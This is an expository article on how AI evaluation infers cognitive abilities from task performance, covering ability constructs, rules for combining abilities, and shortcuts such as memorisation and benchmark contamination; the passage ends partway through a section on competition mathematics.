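# Cognitive Abilities and the Tasks That Measure Them in AI Evaluation

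## What is a cognitive ability, and how does it differ from a task?

In artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation, a cognitive ability is a property of a system that helps it perform well across a range of information-processing tasks. Common examples are planning, spatial reasoning and language comprehension. Evaluators cannot observe an ability directly, so they infer it from how the system does on particular problems, such as whether it answers 85 out of 100 questions correctly or finds its way out of a maze within a minute. Psychologists have made such inferences about people since the end of the nineteenth century. AI researchers mostly reported results without inferring abilities from them, and many have only recently begun to try. Some writers use "capability" instead of "ability", usually with the same meaning.

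### Tasks, items and scores

A task is a set of problems, called items, and a rule for scoring a system on them. A system's performance is how well it does on the items under that rule. A benchmark is a published collection of items that researchers use to score and compare AI systems.

Hernández-Orallo (2017) insists in *From Tasks to Tests* that anyone who wants to measure something with a task must define the task precisely. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of "finding a path through a maze", which is not yet a definite task because mazes vary in width, height, wall layout and goal location. Fixing all of these gives one item. The evaluator must then decide how often each kind of maze appears in the test, and may either copy the frequencies found in the world or favour the mazes that matter most.

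The usual score is an average over items. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, a paper that began as a summer-school lecture in 2014, writes it as follows, with the sum running over every item μ in the set M:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here Φ is the score of the system π, and R(π, μ) is the system's result on the item μ, for instance 1 if it solves a maze and 0 if it doesn't. E is the expected value, the average result over many attempts, since the same system may solve a maze on one run and fail on the next. The weight p(μ) is the probability that the item turns up, and the weights add up to 1. On a benchmark of 100 equally weighted questions, each weight is 1/100 and Φ is the fraction of correct answers.

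A system's average score can depend heavily on how the items are weighted. Suppose a system always solves small mazes and solves large ones one time in five. If half the mazes are small, its score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. If nine in ten are small, the same system scores 0.92. An evaluator could instead report the worst case, which is the result on the item where the system does worst. This would be 0.2 on either test, but it ignores everything the system does well. Averages are far more common. Hernández-Orallo adds that researchers often choose the items on which they test their own method, which can push an apparent average towards a best case.

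### Abilities as constructs

The same paper defines a cognitive ability as a property that makes an individual good at a range of tasks that require processing information. "Cognitive" includes a robot's control of its arm but not the arm's strength. An ability has to cover a range of tasks, so a knack for one puzzle does not count. A system that lacks the ability must do worse on those tasks, though a system that has it may still fail them. These requirements make the definition more than a change of viewpoint from the problems to the system that solves them, although Hernández-Orallo concedes that it may look like only that. General intelligence is the limiting case, an ability that bears on every cognitive task.

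On this account, a task is a measuring instrument, and an ability is a construct, meaning a theoretical quantity that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must infer from measurements. Temperature is similarly inferred from the length of the column of liquid in a thermometer. That inference is safe because physicists know how heat makes the liquid expand. Inferring spatial reasoning from a test score is less secure because no theory of comparable strength connects the two. Consistent scores also don't establish what a test measures. The psychologist Edwin Fleishman illustrates this in the encyclopedia article *Aptitude Testing* with a thermometer, whose readings do not measure specific gravity however steady they are.

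Talk of abilities can seem to commit the "fallacy of reification", the error of treating an abstraction as if it were a concrete thing. Burden replies that all sciences rely on constructs, and that a construct is acceptable when researchers share an understanding of what it means and the tests for it measure what they are meant to measure. That seems right, but each ability still has to meet both conditions, and someone who credits a model with "planning" based on one benchmark has met neither.

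*Development of a Taxonomy of Human Performance* (Theologus, Romashko and Fleishman, 1970) describes how psychologists come to postulate an ability. Suppose that people who score highly on task A also tend to score highly on B and C, but do no better than anyone else on D, E and F. This pattern suggests that A, B and C involve some common process that D, E and F do not. Psychologists postulate an ability to explain the pattern, then refine its definition and limits through further experiments. Spatial visualisation, an ability identified this way, helps to explain performance in aerial navigation, blueprint reading and dentistry, which few people would have grouped together by looking at them.

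It is less clear how much an evaluator must assume about the process that produces a system's results. Burden treats capabilities as hidden factors in a system that cause differences in its test performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for assessing artificial general intelligence, describes abilities by what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so. This is sensible for machines that may work nothing like a brain, but an evaluator must still assume that good results on tasks A, B and C have some common cause. Otherwise, there is no reason to expect a good result on an untried task G.

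### Ability, skill, knowledge and factor

*Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter Hernández-Orallo wrote for the OECD in 2021, uses definitions from psychology to separate abilities from skills, which people mix up in everyday speech. A skill is a learned proficiency at particular tasks, such as programming in Python or playing the guitar, and can improve with practice and instruction. Knowledge is similar to skill but more theoretical. An ability, in a definition the chapter takes from Schuelke and Day (2012), is a "relatively enduring capacity to learn tasks". People's abilities change mainly during childhood and adolescence, but a person can learn, improve or forget a skill at any age.

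Schuelke and Day took their account of skill from Fleishman, whose encyclopedia article makes the same distinction. Fleishman describes an ability as a general trait that may make it easier to learn many specific skills. How well someone operates a turret lathe depends partly on manual dexterity and motor coordination. Dexterity also helps in assembling electrical components, and coordination helps in flying an aeroplane. Operating the lathe is a skill, which even a very dexterous person has to learn.

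These definitions do not quite match the one in *AI Evaluation*. Schuelke and Day tie ability to learning, while Hernández-Orallo's earlier definition mentions only performing well. The difference hardly matters for people, who have to learn almost everything a test might require, but a programmer can build a skill directly into a machine. The OECD chapter allows for this by saying that skills and task performance must develop out of abilities "if not programmed specifically". A high level of skill is therefore decent evidence of ability in a person, but in a machine it may reflect only good engineering. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of board games. Computers surpassed the best human chess players in the late 1990s, but that skill did not carry over to Go, where AI took about twenty more years to reach human level and used a completely different approach.

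A factor is a dimension that researchers extract statistically from correlations among test scores. In factor analysis, as Fleishman describes it, researchers give many tests to many people and compute how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate. They assume that correlated tests measure the same factor and uncorrelated tests measure different ones, and then they try to name the factors. Fleishman regards this as the basic technique for identifying abilities. Hernández-Orallo is more cautious, because a factor describes the scores of a particular group of test-takers and need not correspond to anything one would call an ability. For example, processing speed appears in a standard list of human factors, but he does not think it is properly an ability.

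### The high jump

Reporting an ability rather than a score helps an evaluator predict performance on a new task. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026), which aims to help organisations decide which work to give to AI systems, illustrates this with a high jumper. Knowing that she has cleared 85% of her attempts doesn't tell us whether she will clear the next bar, because the percentage depends on how high the earlier bars were. But if we know that she clears any bar up to two metres and fails above that height, we can predict that she will clear a bar at 1.90 metres and fail at three metres.

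Suppose 85 of the athlete's 100 bars are at two metres or lower, so she clears 85%. If the bars are raised until only ten are that low, she clears 10%. Her ability has not changed, only the weights p(μ) in the formula for the average score. Her reported ability would be two metres both times, and Burden requires that any reported capability stay the same when the mix of easy and hard items changes. In testing, the height of the bar is called the item's demand, and the athlete's level minus the demand is her margin, which is ten centimetres at 1.90 metres and minus one metre at three. Burden suggests that the counterpart of her level for the maze-solving system would be the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve.

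Burden grants that a system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50% on the same test. But if the items were trivially easy, both systems may still be poor, and two systems that both score 99% may differ widely in ability if no item is hard enough to separate them.

Prunty and colleagues call their own high-jump analogy simplistic, and it makes the ability-based approach look easier than it is. The analogy gives the jumper a perfectly sharp limit, whereas real performance tends to decline gradually. Height is also a single dimension, while one benchmark question may require memory, language and reasoning together. Finally, a bar's height can be measured without anyone jumping it, but Prunty and colleagues say that AI benchmarks rarely specify what an individual item requires of a system, or how demanding it is compared with other items. An evaluator who wants to report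 an ability level, as one would report "two metres" for the jumper, must first work out how demanding the items are.

### Why AI measured tasks

That extra labour partly explains why AI researchers were content with scores for so long, but how they understood their own field explains more. John McCarthy, one of its founders, defined AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, which implies that evaluators should measure intelligence. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, another founder, defined it more practically as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Hernández-Orallo argues that most research has followed Minsky, so evaluation has meant checking whether a machine does such things well, which it could do without being intelligent. He suggests that these evaluations assess the researchers more than the system. On this view,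 the team behind the chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov with the help of a powerful machine.

Measuring performance on a task works well for a machine with one purpose, since someone who buys a chess program wants to know how well it plays chess. But it gave an odd picture of progress across the whole field. Machines overtook people at calculation in the nineteenth century, at chess in the 1990s and at television quizzes in the 2010s, but no single system could do all of these things. An engineer could always combine several programs using what Hernández-Orallo calls the "big-switch approach", in which a robot checks whether it is facing a chess board or a bridge table and starts the right program. This increases the number of tasks the system can do without improving anything we would call an ability. The field had advanced enormously by Minsky's definition,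 but nobody could say how far it had come by McCarthy's because there was no instrument to measure it.

This argument led Hernández-Orallo to propose task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. In 2014, his examples of general systems included assistants, cognitive robots and smart houses, which users would adapt to jobs the makers had not foreseen. He admitted that few such systems existed yet and that ability-oriented evaluation in AI had barely begun.

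A test is not ability-oriented just because it is named after an ability. Researchers in automated planning hold a competition with a variety of planning problems, but Hernández-Orallo argues that it does not test the ability to plan. The programs that enter are built to plan, so they never have to recognise that a problem calls for planning. Researchers make that judgement when they install a planning module in a larger application. A general system, by contrast, would have planning as one resource among others.

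Large language models, which a single developer can offer for thousands of uses, have made general systems common. Burden points out that people can combine tasks for such a model in arbitrary ways, for instance by asking it to solve an equation through a Latin poem. The number of trials needed to cover every combination grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary. Two features with ten settings each give a hundred combinations, and six give a million. No evaluator can try them all, so any expectation about the untried combinations must rest on something that carries over from the tried ones. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on awareness in artificial systems, adopts Hernández-Orallo's rule on similar grounds, treating information about abilities as essential to judging how a system will behave outside narrowly controlled conditions.

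Recent attempts to define human-level AI take the same approach. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) specifies a large collection of narrow tasks to test specific cognitive abilities. Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate each of ten broad "faculties", with questions kept private so that no system can have seen the answers in training. *A Definition of AGI* explicitly makes no direct prediction about automation, and Burnell and colleagues hold that anyone who deploys a system must still test it on the work it will do.

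## Why is an ability necessary but not sufficient for doing a task well?

Hernández-Orallo uses driving to show that an ability can be necessary for a task without being sufficient for it. Driving a car takes spatial ability, but a driver must also follow the traffic, handle the controls and remember the rules of the road. It is less clear what "necessary" means here, because Hernández-Orallo makes two different claims: that the task requires the ability, and that performance is worse without it.

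### Strict necessity and contribution

An ability is strictly necessary for a task if no person or system succeeds at the task without it. A weaker claim is that the ability contributes to the task, meaning that people or systems without it do worse, though some may still succeed. Sight is strictly necessary for reading a printed page, while a large vocabulary contributes to it, since a reader can often guess unfamiliar words from context.

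Most abilities come in degrees, so a claim that an ability is strictly necessary should say how much of it is needed. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, give the example of a memory problem in which the number of objects to remember sets the minimum level of memory. If there are five objects, a system that can hold only three has some memory but not enough. Similarly, "driving requires spatial ability" means that below some level of spatial ability, nobody drives successfully.

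What a test result shows about an ability depends on whether the ability is strictly necessary for the task or only contributes to it. Suppose that half the candidates for a driving test have the relevant spatial ability, and that 80% of these pass. If the ability is strictly necessary, none of the other candidates pass, so a pass proves that a candidate has it. If the ability only contributes, perhaps 30% of the others pass too, and a pass raises the probability that a candidate has the ability from 50% to about 73%. The difference is much smaller for a failure, which raises the probability that a candidate lacks the ability to 83% if it is strictly necessary and 78% if it only contributes. In both cases, a failure doesn't prove that the ability is missing, because one in five candidates who have it also fails.

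When an agent fails a task, an evaluator usually wants to know which ability it lacked. Burden and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D environment that must fetch a reward from behind a wall. The agent has to understand that the reward still exists when it is out of sight (object permanence), remember which of three walls hides it, and navigate there over ramps. A weakness in any of these abilities could cause a single failure. But if the agent does well on other items with difficult navigation, and on others that are demanding on memory, it most likely lacks object permanence. Burden and colleagues call this kind of inference triangulation. It requires varied items because, as Burden puts it, each item involves the ability of interest "entangled with many others".

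Triangulation assumes that the agent's strong navigation could not have made up for missing object permanence. If it could have, the failure might mean only that the agent's navigation was not strong enough to compensate. An evaluator therefore needs a combination rule, an assumption about how abilities jointly determine success on an item.

### From margin to probability

Combination rules use the system's margin on each ability, which is its ability level minus the item's demand. Prunty and colleagues rate each demand from 0 to 5 and assume that every step up multiplies the difficulty by the same factor, about 2.72 in their model. They put ability levels on the same logarithmic scale, so a margin of +2 means the system has about 7.4 times as much of the ability as the item demands, and a margin of −1 means it has a little over a third as much. If an item doesn't need an ability, the model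 leaves that ability out.

Performance tends to decline gradually as items get harder, so the model uses a logistic curve, shaped like a flattened S, to turn margins into a probability of success:

P(success) = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For an item that needs only one ability, z is the margin plus a constant α, called the intercept, which makes all items easier or harder together. If the intercept is zero, a margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, margins of +1 and +2 give 0.73 and 0.88, and a margin of −3 gives 0.05. The probability never reaches 0 or 1, so no shortfall makes success impossible. In a model like this, "necessary" must mean that success without the ability is too rare to rely on.

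### How abilities combine

Suppose parking a van in a narrow space takes motor coordination, attention and spatial ability. A driver whose margins on these are +2, +1 and −3 has more than enough coordination and attention but far too little spatial ability. The driver's chance of success depends heavily on how the three margins combine.

The averaging rule lets strengths offset weaknesses:

z = α + (1/K) · Σ m_k

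Here m_k is the margin on ability k, and K is the number of abilities the item needs. The driver's surplus in coordination and attention cancels the spatial shortfall, so the margins average to zero and, with a zero intercept, the probability of success is 0.50. This assumes that one unit of coordination is worth one unit of spatial ability, which is hard to justify because Prunty and colleagues say that the same demand level on two abilities need not be equivalent in absolute terms. They weight all abilities equally because they cannot tell from a single system's results whether an ability matters more or the system has more of it.

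The weakest-link rule counts only the smallest margin:

z = α + min m_k

For the driver z is −3, and the probability is about 0.05, the same as if parking required nothing but spatial ability.

The soft minimum lies between these rules:

z = α − (1/τ) · log[(1/K) · Σ e^(−τ·m_k)]

The parameter τ, called the temperature, sets how much the weakest ability dominates. As τ approaches zero the rule turns into averaging, and as τ grows it approaches the weakest link. For the driver at a temperature of 1, the calculation is:

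(e^(−2) + e^(−1) + e^3) / 3 ≈ (0.14 + 0.37 + 20.09) / 3 ≈ 6.86

z ≈ −log 6.86 ≈ −1.93

This gives a probability of about 0.13. At a temperature of 0.25 it would be 0.35, and at 2 it would be 0.08.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds. If an item needed only one ability and the intercept were zero, the odds of failing it would be e^(−m) to 1. The driver's odds of failure are therefore 0.14 to 1 on coordination, 0.37 to 1 on attention and about 20 to 1 on spatial ability. The soft minimum at a temperature of 1 takes the ordinary average of these odds, which the largest figure dominates. Averaging the margins is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the cube root, which makes success and failure equally likely here. The weakest-link rule uses only the worst odds.

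Burden and colleagues multiply probabilities instead when abilities cannot make up for one another. They modelled the results of the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents looked for rewards in a simulated arena, by multiplying the probabilities for navigation and vision, because navigation skills are useless to an agent that cannot see. They describe multiplication as the numerical counterpart of "and". For the van driver, the product is 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.05, or about 0.03. The table compares this driver with one whose margins are all +1.

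| Combination rule | Margins +2, +1, −3 | Margins +1, +1, +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Soft minimum, temperature 1 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Weakest link | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Averaging, the soft minimum and the weakest link all give the same chance of success for a driver whose abilities are equally strong. The product gives a lower chance because it treats each ability as a separate opportunity to fail.

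No single rule for combining abilities is likely to suit every task. Prunty and colleagues suggest that careful planning can make up for a poor memory for things one has to do later. But excellent spatial reasoning won't help someone drive if they cannot remember how to work the controls. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives recognising a person as an example of a task where abilities can compensate for each other, since one can use either the face or the voice. Averaging the margins describes even this case badly. It would give someone with a margin of +3 on faces and −3 on voices a 0.50 chance of success, when they could rely on the face. Using the larger margin alone would give 0.95.

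Prunty and colleagues use the soft minimum with a temperature of 1 because it worked best overall on simulated test-takers. They leave open whether real tasks follow it.

### When an ability is necessary

Under full averaging, no single ability is strictly necessary, because a large enough surplus in other abilities can offset any finite shortfall. The van driver would have a 0.95 chance of parking successfully, with no improvement in spatial ability, if the margins on coordination and attention added up to 12. Any one ability is also sufficient if the driver has enough of it. Averaging therefore contradicts both halves of "necessary but not sufficient", although more of any required ability always improves the driver's chances.

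The weakest-link rule fits Hernández-Orallo's phrase much better, because every required ability is necessary and none is sufficient. But under this rule, only the bottleneck ability contributes to performance. Raising the driver's coordination margin from +2 to +3 does not affect performance, and neither does lowering it to zero. So an ability can be necessary for a task but have no visible effect on performance among people who all have enough of it.

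The soft minimum at a temperature of 1 comes close to strict necessity. No matter how much the van driver's coordination and attention improve, the probability of success can rise only from 0.127 to 0.130. But the formula can also raise the probability when an item becomes more demanding. If parking also took a fourth ability, on which the driver had a margin of +3, the probability would rise from 0.13 to 0.16, because the formula divides by the number of abilities. Averaging has the same flaw. Prunty and colleagues divide the sum of the margins by the number of abilities so that items with different numbers of demands remain comparable.

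Whether an ability is necessary also depends on who or what might attempt the task. Suppose that abilities combine by averaging, but that no human driver has a margin above +3 on coordination or attention. Then anyone with a spatial margin below −6 has less than a 0.50 chance of success. A researcher who studied only people could reasonably conclude that parking a van requires a minimum of spatial ability. But a machine with margins of +9 on attention and +3 on coordination would have a 0.50 chance with a spatial margin of −12. A machine might also use a shortcut that doesn't draw on spatial ability at all.

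The numbers are invented, but people and machines do differ in this way. As Prunty and colleagues point out, employers can usually assume that adult applicants share basic perceptual and reasoning capacities. An AI system may know far more facts than any person and still struggle to act in a visually complex environment. A claim that an ability is necessary may therefore hold for people but not for machines, even if both combine their abilities by the same rule.

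### Evidence from people

Research on people often gives evidence that an ability contributes to performance without showing that it is strictly necessary. The National Research Council's *Spatial Abilities* (2015), a chapter in a report on assessing military recruits, concludes that spatial tests help predict important military outcomes even after accounting for general mental ability. This suggests that spatial ability affects those outcomes, but it does not show that recruits below a certain level always fail.

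Fleishman's research programme used both ideas. In a 1971 study, Theologus and colleagues asked nine university students to rate 38 tasks on 37 abilities. For each ability, the students first decided whether the task required it. If it did, they used a seven-point scale to estimate the lowest level a person could have and still do the task without error. This method treats a requirement as a threshold, as the weakest-link rule does, although someone below the threshold might still do the task with a few mistakes.

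The researchers then used the ratings to predict average performance on the tasks, with a regression that adds up weighted ratings. Three of the ability scales together correlated 0.64 with performance, accounting for about 41% of the variation between tasks. Because the regression compares tasks, not people, it cannot show whether anyone's strength in one ability made up for a weakness in another, even though it adds the ratings together. Theologus and colleagues had a common measure of performance for only 27 of the tasks, and they cautioned that the findings still needed cross-validation.

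Educational researchers have models for both possibilities. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that express the probability of a correct answer in terms of the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) sets out a compensatory version for human learners with several skills:

P(correct) = σ(Σ a_k · θ_k + β)

Here θ_k is the learner's level on skill k, β reflects the question's difficulty, and a_k is the weight of that skill in that question. Algebra can count for more than reading in one question and for less in another. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) instead uses a non-compensatory model, for examinations in which strength in one skill cannot make up for weakness in another. Both choices are sensible for different kinds of question, but choosing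 a model is not evidence that people's abilities combine that way.

There is some evidence of bottlenecks. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) cites research indicating that limited working memory or processing speed can hold back people's reasoning and learning. It argues that a simple average can overstate general competence when a foundational ability is weak. It also notes that people who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on others, which makes the combination rules hard to tell apart in human data. Someone with equal margins on every ability has the same chance of success under averaging, the soft minimum and the weakest link. Only people with uneven profiles, like the van driver's, can reveal which rule is right, and there are probably few of them.

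Necessary condition analysis, a technique from management research, tests whether an ability is strictly necessary for a task. Researchers plot performance against the ability and check whether the corner for low ability and high performance is empty. A correlation can't show this, because performance can tend to rise with ability whether or not that corner is empty. But an empty corner doesn't prove that the ability is necessary. If abilities tend to go together, few people with very poor spatial ability, for example, will have the exceptional strengths needed to offset it, so the corner may be empty only because the sample included no such people.

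### A comparison on language models

AI systems have more uneven profiles than people, so they may be better subjects for comparing combination rules. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested 11 language models on 1,040 planning problems of eight types. The models answered directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or inside a harness that let them keep notes in files. The researchers then fitted several statistical models to the results. The version they preferred has two abilities and multiplies two probabilities, where b_k is the item's difficulty on ability k:

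P(correct) = σ(θ_1 − b_1) · σ(θ_2 − b_2)

Huang and colleagues interpret one ability as working out which actions are possible and what each would change, and the other as working out which goals the system can reach at all. On held-out answers, the product model was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 84.7% for both a compensatory model with two abilities and a model with only one. The product model also assigned better probabilities to these answers, with an average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 0.325, compared with 0.353 for the compensatory model and 0.357 for the single-ability model. They conclude that strength in one planning ability cannot fully offset weakness in the other.

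The comparison is less favourable to the product rule than it seems. The compensatory model adds a system's two abilities, with the same weights on every item, and subtracts the item's difficulty. The sum is a single number, so the model cannot distinguish a system with levels of 3 and 1 from a system with levels of 2 and 2. A one-ability model could make all the same predictions, so it is unsurprising that the compensatory model did hardly any better. The results are good evidence that one number is not enough to describe how these systems plan. To test whether the two abilities compensate for each other, Huang and colleagues would need to let each ability's weight vary from item to item, as the compensatory model for human learners does.

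## Can a system do the task without the ability?

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines of code that averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of about 100. Few people would say that such a small program has the reasoning abilities that IQ tests measure in people, so its score needs another explanation.

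A shortcut is a way of getting test items right without using the ability the evaluator wants to measure. Shortcuts make a good score weaker evidence of that ability. If a shortcut lets candidates who lack spatial ability pass a driving test as often as those who have it, a pass is no evidence of spatial ability.

### Writing a program for the test

IQ tests rely on a few kinds of question. Sanghi and Dowe listed nine common ones and wrote rules for some. Their program first searches a question for keywords. If it finds "what", "which" or "insert" together with "number", "digit", "sequence" or "series", it treats the question as a number sequence. It then checks whether the numbers fit a familiar pattern, such as an arithmetic progression, a geometric progression or the Fibonacci series, and calculates the next number. In another kind of question, such as "wi..nt", the test-taker must find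 two letters that complete the first word and begin the second. The program tries entries from a word list until it finds letters that fit, such as "se", which makes "wise" and "sent".

These rules work only on questions that Sanghi and Dowe had prepared for. They admit that a small change in format could make the program fail, and they reformatted most of the questions by hand before entering them. They had not yet written rules for several other kinds of question, including codes, directions and comparisons. For questions they could not enter, such as those with pictures, they gave the program the average score from guessing, which is a quarter of a mark if there are four options.

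The average also depends on the choice of tests. Eight of the twelve came from the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged about 105.5 on those. On the other four it averaged 77.75, including scores of 59 and 60. Sanghi and Dowe explain that it did well on tests heavy in mathematics and pattern-finding, and badly on those that needed general knowledge or an understanding of language.

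Sanghi and Dowe do not say outright whether the program was intelligent. They allow that some readers might conclude it was, but they also offer another conclusion, that IQ tests are easy to automate because giving one takes little more than a list of questions with known answers. They contrast IQ tests with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge can follow up on any answer, so a programmer cannot prepare a rule for each question.

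Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, call the 2003 program "elementary" and note that it was far smaller than Deep Blue. They cite it in response to a 2011 challenge from the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who offered to have experts write a unique set of intelligence tests for a computer. New tests make it harder to program for known kinds of question, but only if the questions differ in kind and not just in wording. The program shows that an average IQ score need not reflect average ability.

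### Cues in the items

A system that learns from data can pick up shortcuts that nobody designed. Test items often contain statistical cues, such as words that tend to go with the right answer, and training rewards a system for using any cue that helps it answer correctly.

The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out in 2012, was an attempt to stop systems from passing a test without the ability it measures. In its best-known item, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the system must decide what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The two sentences are otherwise identical, so a system should need some common sense about objects and containers to get both right.

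Items for the Winograd Schema Challenge proved hard to write without cues that give away the answer. Levesque and his colleagues warned against sentences such as one where women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant. Pills cannot be pregnant, so a system can answer from word associations alone. By 2019 language models were answering about 90% of the original items correctly, but many researchers doubted that the models had the common sense the challenge was meant to require. That year a group at the Allen Institute for AI released WinoGrande, a successor with about 44,000 items. The group used an algorithm to filter out items that a simple classifier could answer from word associations. Later models did well on WinoGrande too, but their results did little to settle the dispute about common sense.

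### Items the system has seen before

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where many test questions appear with their answers. Researchers call this overlap between training data and tests contamination. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes test-data contamination, where the training data contain the test items or near-copies of them, from task contamination, where they contain many other examples of the same task. A model that has seen only three school mathematics problems of a certain kind may have to reason through the next one, while a model that has seen ten thousand may complete it as a familiar pattern.

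Copies of the test items in a model's training data are a problem because the model can answer them from memory. Task contamination, where the training data includes other examples of the same type of task, is harder to judge. A pupil who has done hundreds of practice problems has also learned to recognise the type, and we usually call that a skill. But the score is not evidence of a broader ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

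*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested four small models for signs that they had seen MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Their contamination scores ranged from 26.3% for Gemma-2-2B to 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, compared with about 14.8% for an older model, Pythia-1.4B. The same test found no sign of contamination on a version of GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, that kept the original wording but gave the arithmetic operators new meanings. These results are good evidence that the models had seen MATH problems, but a model that has seen a problem might still solve it by reasoning, so evaluators also need a way to tell whether it relied on memory.

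### Changing what should not matter

The standard method is to change an item in a way that should not affect the score of a system with the ability, and check whether it does. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains two such changes. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a system that reasons should still give the right answer, while one that has memorised the wording may not. If a small edit to the meaning changes the right answer, a system that reasons should change its answer too, but one that relies on memory will tend to repeat the old one.

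A lower score on the edited items doesn't prove memorisation if the edit also made them harder. To keep the difficulty constant, *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) rewords a problem and replaces its numbers with others of similar size, but leaves the logic alone. The model has to answer both versions without writing out any working. If it can answer only the original, it has probably memorised it. If it can answer both, it may be able to do the calculation internally.

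In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles, changing constraints or numbers so that the familiar answer was wrong. When a model found an unintended but valid answer, they reworded the puzzle to rule it out. The best of their eleven models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they repeated the well-known solution. Among the five open models, Qwen 2.5 7B did best with 74 correct answers, no more than half, and Mistral 7B had the fewest with 33. Prompts that encouraged structured thinking helped but did not close the gap.

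### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as models, so we can check whether the altered riddles were simply harder. In one familiar riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is no trick.

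Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 30 pairs of riddles ten times each. Each pair had a genuine riddle and an altered version with no trick. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 adults who took part answered six items each and got 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right. The altered riddles were easier for people, so extra difficulty probably doesn't explain the models' lower scores on them. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

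Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly. When a model had memorised a riddle well, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. This is strong evidence that the models relied on memory, because a model that worked out each answer from the text should not do worse on an altered riddle when it knows the original.

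The drop was statistically significant for all nine models, but its size varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and answered 91% of all items correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest. Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, so the results may not show the best these models can do.

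### False beliefs

Extended reasoning seems to help on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. In the classic test, a character in a story puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it. A reader who understands that the character now has a false belief will expect the character to look in the original place.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an early dispute about whether language models have theory of mind. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know his hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman made small changes to such tasks that removed the false belief. In one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 failed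 to take this into account.

Newer models may have been trained on Ullman's examples, so *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses new ones written on the same principles, with two items for each of seven kinds of change. On five of these kinds, Claude with extended reasoning scored 100%, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini scored 90%, GPT-5 scored 85%, and Claude without extended reasoning scored 70%. On the other two kinds, no model got any item fully right. In one of these items, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is out Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When he returns he can see the flower, so he has no reason to look on the chest. Claude answered that he would look on the chest, calling this "a classic false belief task".

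Some benchmark results suggest that the models fail these items because they are matching a familiar template. De Haan and colleagues, who reproduce those results from another study, doubt this and suspect that the models cannot picture the scene. On ParaphrasedToMi, a set of stories reworded to remove misleading cues, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 100% when a character's belief was false and only 36% when it was true. A system that treated every story as a false-belief test would score 100% and 0%. OpenAI's o3-mini went from 62.5% to 99.5% on false beliefs as its reasoning effort rose from low to high, but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true ones. More reasoning changed which items it got right but left its average at 64%. The pattern is not universal, since the larger o1 improved slightly on true beliefs with more effort, from 37% to 49%.

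### Competition mathematics

The strongest results for newer models come from mathematics. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition, and transformed their text in 13 ways. For example, they inserted "not not" before adjectives, reversed the order of the words, interleaved two problems, or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. The mathematics and the answer stayed the same, and the prompt explained how to decode the text when necessary.

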